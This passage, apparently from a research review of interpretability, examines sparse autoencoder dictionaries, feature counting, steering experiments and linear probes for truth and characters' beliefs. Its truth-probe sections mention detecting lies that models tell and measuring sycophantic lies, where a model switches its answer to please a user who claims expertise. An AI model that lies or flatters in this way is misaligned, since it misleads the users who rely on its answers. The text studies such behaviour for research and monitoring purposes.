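Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found a similar pattern in the middle of Llama-3.1 8B. With an average of 32 active latents, dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents explained 65%, 68%, 70% and 72% of the variance. Their formula gives a ceiling of 76%, but a JumpReLU dictionary with only 32,000 latents reached 76.3% by using about 100 active latents per token. The ceiling therefore depends on how many latents the researcher allows to be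 active, so we can't treat it as the share of the model that consists of features.

A lower error doesn't guarantee better latents. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent but reveal nothing about the model. They therefore also checked whether single latents matched 61 properties that one would expect a language model to represent, such as sentiment or the language of a text. In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better on this test.

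Larger dictionaries also need more data, since an SAE can't learn a feature that is missing from its training data. If a feature is present on one token in 10 million, a random sample of 20 million tokens has about a 14% chance of not containing it. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of different activation vectors needed grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, from 20–40 million for 16,000 latents to 160–320 million for 128,000. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 experiments, the training data needed grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power 0.65. They point out that this slower growth can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

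### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the dictionary with 34 million latents. To look for a concept, they gave Sonnet a short text such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described each latent, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept.

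They repeated this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts that were common in the training data usually had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, this is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

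Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, the rarest concept in a dictionary with ten times as many live latents should be about ten times rarer.

This finding helps predict what a dictionary will contain, but it is weaker evidence of what the model represents. The SAEs' training data was very similar to Sonnet's, so when a rare concept has no latent, we can't tell whether the model never formed the feature or the SAE rarely saw it. Sonnet's knowledge of the missing boroughs is evidence that the SAE was at least partly responsible. The model may also not need a separate feature for each borough. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York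 state".

### Would full coverage take billions or trillions of latents?

A widely repeated estimate comes from OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced Gao and colleagues' work. OpenAI wrote in a list of limitations that to map all the concepts in frontier models, "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". It had just mentioned the loss of performance with the 16 million latents, but it gave no calculation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* changed "may need to" to "would have to", which makes the estimate sound more certain than it was.

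Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, but they had no estimate of the total. If they were short by a factor of 100, the total would be about a billion.

The rule about concept frequency gives some support to a figure in the billions, if rare concepts have their own features, but much less to one in the trillions. A concept that occurs once in a trillion tokens would appear only about ten times in 10 trillion tokens of training data, and a model probably wouldn't form a separate feature for most such concepts. However, Templeton and colleagues established the rule for concepts with one-word names, and a model may have many features that no word describes. The scaling law doesn't settle the number of features either. With 32 active latents, it predicts that a trillion latents would still leave 22%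 of the variance unexplained, so by that standard no dictionary of any size would be complete.

Training such a dictionary would also take an enormous amount of compute. A billion latents is about 62 times as many as 16 million. The SAE would need about 15 times as much data if the data needed grows as m^0.65, and 62 times as much if it grows in proportion to the dictionary. Compute grows with the product of dictionary size and data, so training a billion latents as thoroughly as 16 million would take roughly 900 to 3,900 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer of Sonnet with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

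### Steering and ablation

Researchers can test whether the model uses a latent's direction by steering the model, which means fixing the latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Their tests with computer code are more informative, because code has a definite correct output. One latent was active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. The researchers gave Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set this latent to five times its maximum. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Another latent was active on many kinds of programming errors, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English.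 Raising this latent made Sonnet predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have given without the error.

These results are good evidence that the labels capture something about how the directions affect the model. But activations several times the normal maximum may have effects that the latent never has in ordinary use. Ablation, which sets a latent to zero where it is normally active, tests more directly whether the model uses the latent. Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated latents one at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los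 Angeles Lakers.

The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so activation alone would have been a poor guide to these effects. When the question was about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as one would expect. Templeton and colleagues admit they picked this example partly because it worked well. For some other prompts, the latents with large effects represented only the input or the output, with no visible steps in between.

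Gao and colleagues measured the effects of ablation more systematically in GPT-2 small by removing single latents and calculating how widely the effect spread over the possible tokens at the current and following positions. A change that affected every token equally would score 100%. Latents scored 10–14%, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream and about 64% for a random change. So the typical latent has a fairly specific effect, although this measure doesn't test whether the effect matches the latent's label.

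Steering also works on newer models. He et al. looked for latents that were active while a model refused a harmful request, and report that selected ones steered Qwen3 models towards refusing. They counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so the score may partly reflect wording rather than whether the model declined to help.

In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with directions found by a simpler method. They took the examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. Most of the resulting directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latent succeeded. But each direction came from only a handful of examples, and probes trained on more data might do better.

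### More interpretable directions than dimensions

The SAE results support the claim that language models have more interpretable directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary has eight latents for each of the 512 neurons. Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's width, but it is certainly far below the 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary. Even if only one in a hundred of these latents had a clear meaning of its own, there would be 120,000 interpretable directions, more than the published width of any language model. Tests on selected latents also show that at least some of these directions affect the output in ways that match their labels.

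This doesn't show that Sonnet has 12 million features. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several latents, and every dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained. SAEs can also find latents that look interpretable even in networks with random weights.

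## Why the size of a dictionary is not a count of the model's features

Even the number of live latents with a clear meaning in an SAE can be higher or lower than the number of features in the model. For some features, such as the day of the week, several counts are equally correct.

### One feature, several latents

As a dictionary grows, several latents with narrower meanings often replace one with a broad meaning. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. One latent was active on base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary instead had one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Both dictionaries described the same model, so the two extra latents can't mean that the model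 had gained two features.

The larger dictionary may be right. If the model's later layers treat base64 letters and digits differently, the smaller dictionary merged several features into one. To find out, a researcher would have to change each of the three latents separately and check whether the model responds differently to each change.

An SAE can also have more latents than the model has features if it learns a latent for each combination of features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because they can produce the same vector with less total activation. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and both have strength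 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single "blue square" latent needs only 1.41. The excess grows quickly with more properties. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, 30 features could turn into 1,000 latents.

### Which latents add something new

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask moved latents from one SAE into another to separate new latents from re-divided old ones. They compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They called a latent in the larger SAE a reconstruction latent if its cosine similarity with some latent in the smaller SAE was above 0.7, and a novel latent otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel.

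They then added the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the smaller SAE already contained the same information and the reconstruction now included it twice. Adding all the novel latents at once reduced the error by almost 10%. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, was about words like "suggest" and "note".

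The result is fairly encouraging for counting features, at least in small dictionaries. The larger SAE apparently used 879 latents for roughly what the smaller one covered with 768, so most of its additional latents carried new information. But the cut-off of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, can count a latent as novel even though it contains nothing new. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and barely counts as old, but one that combines three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel.

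The test also relies on two SAEs of the same size learning mostly the same latents. This was true for the GPT-2 SAEs, where Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents. Where it isn't true, many latents will look novel only because the two SAEs started from different random weights.

### Different random seeds

If SAEs find the features that the model really uses, the seed, which determines an SAE's random starting weights, shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They paired the latents one to one, first by comparing encoders and then by comparing decoders, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7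 in each. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Many unshared latents had a clear meaning. One, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. One could therefore argue that the features are real and that each SAE finds only some of them, but then the number of distinct latents becomes very large. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine, about 100,000 latents appeared only once, three times the number in each dictionary. Their curve suggests that training more SAEs would keep adding new latents.

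Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar latent, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. With training on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

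Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

The effect of the seed depends on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty, 76–81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs. The penalty probably helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who also used a sparsity penalty, found so much agreement. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents match the model's individual features. If the penalty always favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square",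 every run may find the same combinations.

Unstable latents aren't simply noise, because they lay in much the same part of the activation space in different runs, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own random directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but a typical latent for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The latents for the 20 features were in the same region across runs but divided it up differently, so they couldn't show how many features were there.

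The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, an SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 29% of its latents closely matched those of the reference SAE. With 5 million, only 2% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its set of latents has stabilized.

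### Latents in networks with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned no features from text. If SAEs find interpretable latents in such a model, interpretability alone can't show that the latents in a trained model are features it has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers in one version, kept only the trained token embeddings in another, and used the models as they were before training in a third.

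Researchers trained SAEs with 64 latents per dimension on the trained and random networks. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The trained and random networks scored about the same for the largest model, but the trained network scored higher for the smallest.

A token has the same embedding every time it occurs, so even random layers turn each occurrence of "small" into similar vectors. One latent in a random network was active on "small" and another on "tasks", which makes them easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

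Random weights can also preserve superposition that is already in the input. If the input is h = Wx, where x lists the feature strengths and the columns of W are their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

Rh = (RW)x

The result has the same sparse strengths along new directions, so an SAE can find sparse structure in a layer even when that structure comes entirely from the text.

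Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between trained and random networks, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Trained and random networks also differ in how stable their latents are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, very few latents reappeared across seeds, although the latents' explanations could still score well.

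In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model, either fixing parts of it at random values or limiting how far each latent's direction could move from its random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The scores are a good reason to distrust the usual tests. But the limited movement still allows a lot of learning, because a latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start.

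### What a dictionary misses

SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for some London boroughs. This suggested that SAEs overlook rare concepts, but nobody knew whether the model had a separate feature for each borough. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents.

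The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. So even a dictionary of exactly the right size can consist mostly of latents that match no feature. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type recovered only three of the 3,200.

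A dictionary can also miss a common feature through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". It can use one fewer active latent on "lion" by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then seems to mean "starts with L, except for lion". If this happened for every word that starts with L, the general latent would never be active, and the dictionary would lack a feature that the model has.

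*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption with first-letter features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Larger dictionaries help with rare concepts, but the added absorption is a reason to doubt that a large enough dictionary would be complete. According to Ghosh and colleagues' results, more training data doesn't reliably help either.

Some of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from features missing from its dictionary. On text where the larger GPT-2 SAE's "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's. But we can't convert the total error into a number of missing features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made entirely of sparse features, with no noise, and the SAEs still left 29% of the variance unexplained.

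### How many features are the days of the week?

Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that when a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the names of the weekdays, the resulting vectors form a circle, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday next to Monday. Such a feature has more than one dimension and can't be split into independent parts, because the two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other. If the first is at its maximum, the second has to be zero. A plane with temperature on one axis and price on the other can be split, because either can vary without the other.

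Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. All the descriptions in this table give exactly the same seven vectors.

| Description | Number of parts | Parts active on most days |
|---|---|---|
| One feature whose value is an angle | 1 | 1 |
| Two coordinates, which can be negative | 2 | 2 |
| Three latents, 120 degrees apart | 3 | 2 |
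| One latent for each day | 7 | 1 |

An SAE needs at least three latents to cover the plane containing the days of the week, because latent activations can't be negative. With three latents, the activations for a day add up to 1.64 on average. With seven, one for each day, they always add up to 1, so a sparsity penalty on this sum favors seven if the SAE has enough latents. A larger SAE could have separate latents for Monday in a diary and Monday in a timetable, and this splitting has no natural stopping point.

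The circle is an example of superposition if the days are seven separate features sharing two dimensions, but not if they form a single two-dimensional feature. The choice between these descriptions also determines what counts as an error. The average of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday points in exactly the same direction as the vector for Tuesday. This is interference if the days are separate features, but a reasonable summary of "Monday or Wednesday" if they form one circular feature.

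In the discussion below Bussmann and Leask's post, one of them said that their SAE with 768 latents had a single, general weekday latent, while the one with 49,152 had latents for individual days and others that were active on several days. The general weekday latent was close to the average of the latents for individual days. If the circle were centred on zero, that average would be zero, so the days probably also share a direction meaning "this is a weekday", which brings the number of dimensions to three.

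Curved features seem to be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Goodfire, found curves or surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Gradually moving an activation vector from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers. The model therefore seems to use the positions in between, which would be surprising if it represented the days as seven unrelated features.

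Bhalla and colleagues then asked how SAEs represent these shapes. In theory, an SAE could use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinates, or give each stretch of the curve its own latent. The five types of SAE they trained did something in between, using more latents than the shape has dimensions, with overlapping ranges. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, each active every ten years, and others for the decade. With ten of each, 20 latents could cover the 100 years of a century.

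This is a plausible reason why seeds matter. If an SAE can divide a circle in many equally good ways, runs with different seeds will divide it differently. This explanation fits the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found, though they caution that it may not account for all of them.

Bhalla and colleagues found that merging latents with similar directions doesn't reliably correct the count, because latents that act as coordinates can be perpendicular, and so can latents for distant parts of a circle. Looking at which latents are active together and which exclude one another worked better. Using a statistical model of these relationships, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard this as a workaround, since many latents also respond to other things and blur the groups.

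### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). The size of a dictionary with all three properties would be a real count of features, but they argue that no dictionary size gives such a set.

The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The GPT-2 SAEs also showed no sign of reaching a size that captured every feature. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the error by 18%, and doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 still reduced it by 5%.

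To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each original direction with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

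This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the parts fully account for them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Even if the direction for "Einstein" overlaps with the one for "scientist", the model may still have a separate Einstein feature, since related features can overlap, like "Christmas" and "December". A better test would be whether later layers respond to Einstein in a way that the separate parts don't explain.

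The differences between seeds are evidence against there being a single best dictionary, especially for large TopK dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, more data makes two SAEs converge on the same latents. One condition is that a single best dictionary exists. A circle violates this condition if an SAE can divide it in many equally good ways.

Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence is only about what SAEs find, so the model might still have a natural set of features that another method could recover. For now, they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This seems sensible for someone who wants to steer a model, but it means no longer treating the number of features as a fact about the model.

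### What counting can still establish

Counting only the latents that pass stricter tests can still give a lower bound on the number of features. About 8,550 of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionary reappeared in almost every run. Even the widest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions, so there are at least five times as many reproducible directions as dimensions. Few latents are stable in a random network, and removing the stable ones harms the trained network most. These results are stronger evidence for superposition than the size of any dictionary.

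The 8,550 figure still isn't a count of features, because some of these latents may be combinations like "blue square" or pieces of the same circle. All 96 SAEs also saw the same data in the same order, so their agreement doesn't show how much the latents depend on the data. Agreement between different methods would be more convincing. Leask and colleagues found that the meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, but both methods are SAEs and may share the same biases. Researchers could next remove the stable latents that add no new information and test whether each of the rest has its own effect on the model.

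One could also count independent dimensions instead of latents. The weekday circle then counts as two, or three with the shared direction, however many latents describe it. The count for a whole layer can't exceed the layer's width, so it can't reveal superposition by itself. Bhalla and colleagues instead count each feature's dimensions separately, and define superposition as occurring when the total exceeds the layer's width. With this method, researchers don't have to decide whether a circle is one feature or seven, but they still have to decide how to separate one feature from another.

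Parameter decomposition writes the model's weights as a sum of simpler components and looks for a set in which only a few matter for any given input. Ideally, each component is one step of the computation, such as a rule for finding the day two days later. On the weekday circle, that rule is a rotation by about 103 degrees, whichever day it starts from. Parameter decomposition would therefore count one component where an SAE might have seven latents.

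But the same weights also allow other counts. If vᵢ is the vector for day i, written as a column, a lookup table for the rule has seven entries, each of which detects one day and writes the vector for the day two days later. Added together, they give

v₃v₁ᵀ + v₄v₂ᵀ + … + v₂v₇ᵀ = 3.5 × the rotation matrix

The lookup table and the rotation are therefore the same matrix, apart from a constant factor. If each component can read only one direction and write only one, the matrix needs at least two components. A rule that only a few components should matter for each input counts against the lookup table, because the day vectors overlap and every entry responds to every day. That rule doesn't settle whether to count the rotation as one component or two, which depends on how complicated a single component may be.

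## Features for beliefs, speakers and characters

Superposition gives a model room for a separate feature for every author and character in its training data, but the model could also represent them all by combining a few features in different ways. Researchers have looked for features for beliefs and characters by training probes to detect truth and other people's beliefs, and by steering models along directions for traits such as deceptiveness.

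It is often hard to tell what such a direction represents. Suppose a probe gives a high reading for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and a low one for the same claim about Sydney. The direction may represent which claims the model uses as facts when it answers questions. It may instead represent the model's prediction of whether the writer would agree with the claim, or only how often "Canberra" and "capital" occur together.

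*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough for having beliefs, and that even a representation of the world need not be a belief. For example, people can imagine that Sydney is the capital of Australia without believing it. Even when an intervention shows that a model uses a direction, the conclusions we can draw depend on the task the model is doing.

### Probes for truth

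In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

To find where a model might represent truth, Marks and Tegmark asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced its activation vectors, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Some of the vectors that strongly affected the answer were at the end of the statement, where the model has already read all of it, so the researchers trained their probes there.

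Their simplest probe is the average vector for true statements minus the average vector for false ones. They compared it with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe. If the model's truth direction overlaps with another feature's direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to avoid interference, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". The difference in averages doesn't have this problem if the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

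In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The truth probes probably detect more than how probable a text is, although truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in this dataset. The evidence comes from statements with "not", which are often improbable when true. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, while truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements did much better.

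Marks and Tegmark then added each direction to the model's activations while it labelled statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
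|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model uses a direction. The last row complicates the truth interpretation because a direction for likely text also had a large effect, even though it classified true and false statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is partly because truth and probability are closely linked in the Spanish statements, but they list the result as an open question.

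The experiment shows that the model uses the direction when someone asks it to label a statement, but not that it relies on the statement for anything else. A stricter test would make the model treat "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true and then ask which currency a visitor to Chicago needs. Marks and Tegmark also can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements are uncontroversial. Their direction could represent what most authors would agree with.

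### Why some probes fail on negated statements

Many probes trained only on affirmative statements fail when the statement contains "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with two directions. They fitted the following formula to activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096:

activation vector ≈ average for the topic + τg + τps

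Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and s points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

According to this formula, the averages for true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(g + s), so a probe trained only on them learns the direction g + s. For negated statements, the averages differ by 2(g − s). The probe therefore separates them by

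2(g + s) · (g − s) = 2(|g|² − |s|²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than s. If the two have the same length, it can't separate true statements from false ones, and if s is longer, it labels true statements false and false ones true.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a reversal. It measures probes by their AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. From layer 4 on, probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on similar statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. In the formula, s is longer than g in the early layers and shorter later.

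Bürger and colleagues found that the direction g separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether or not they contain "not". It also works for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German. They found a similar pair of directions in several other models. A classifier built on this result was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, although it was trained only on simple factual statements.

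The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without the word "not". For "The city of Paris is not in France", τ and p are both −1, so their product is 1. The direction s may therefore represent only that Paris and France belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call close association. In that case, one of the two directions represents truth and the other represents something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. So finding two directions doesn't mean that the model has two kinds of belief. Bürger and colleagues' evidence comes from classification, so it doesn't show which of the two directions the model acts on.

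### General and narrow truth directions

Some newer evidence suggests that models have many truth directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them transferred well to the other four. This counts against the view that the probe detects what the model believes about the world, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in these data. A feature for whether a statement fits the text's setting would also explain the result.

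The probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model science questions, then asking again after a user who claimed to have a PhD gave a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This label is debatable, because an honest person might also change their mind after hearing from an expert. If the model sometimes really updates its answer, a good truth probe should give the new answer a high reading, and would therefore score poorly on these data.

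In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements went against the user's expectations, and they counted those statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that detected only whether a statement is true should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether the model does as expected should have an AUROC near 1. The results were close to chance, so the probes measured neither reliably.

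When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists, though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. They also looked for narrow directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations. After removing four general directions, they could still train a probe for each kind of truth that performed well on that kind and close to chance on the others.

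But we can't count truth features by counting these probes. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction, and the first probe has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Removing the probe's direction still leaves 60% of the difference between true and false statements, so a second probe at right angles to the first can also work, even though there is only one feature. The narrow probes may also have found things that correlate with truth within one kind of statement, such as which characters and objects belong to the same novel.

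The angle between two probes can also be misleading. The activations in this study vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions and still give almost the same readings. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one performed on the other's data. A cosine weighted toward the directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%.

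Ying and colleagues also tested which directions the model uses. Steering along a narrow direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may play no part in making the model's answers truthful. If so, the probe that works on the widest range of statements isn't necessarily the best guide to what the model uses when it answers.

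### What a character believes

A model that reads a story has to keep track of what the characters believe as well as what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied this in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, the barista Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After the story, the model reads a claim such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk".

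Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the activations of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. One kind was trained to detect whether a claim is true according to a story's protagonist, and the other whether it is true according to an all-knowing observer. Probes could detect the observer's view from many heads. For the protagonist's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

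These heads probably contain more than the facts needed to work out the protagonist's belief. Noor's view matches the observer's if she saw the swap and is the opposite if she missed it. Suppose a head had only two features, one for whether the claim is true and one for whether Noor saw the swap. A linear probe could then classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% if they are equally common. Probes on the best heads were somewhat more than 75% accurate.

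Zhu and colleagues then asked two models what the protagonist believes and steered the heads while the models answered. The "joint" direction in the table is for claims that the protagonist believes are true but the observer believes are false.

| Model | Direction added | Protagonist is right | Protagonist is wrong | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
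| Mistral-7B | Protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Joint | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model that only shifted toward answers in which the protagonist is wrong would improve on one version and get worse on the other. That shift seems to account for most of the change in DeepSeek-7B. In Mistral-7B, the share of stories with both answers correct nearly doubled, which is fairly good evidence that the direction helps the model attribute beliefs. The direction for the protagonist's view had no such effect on its own, even though a probe could decode that view.

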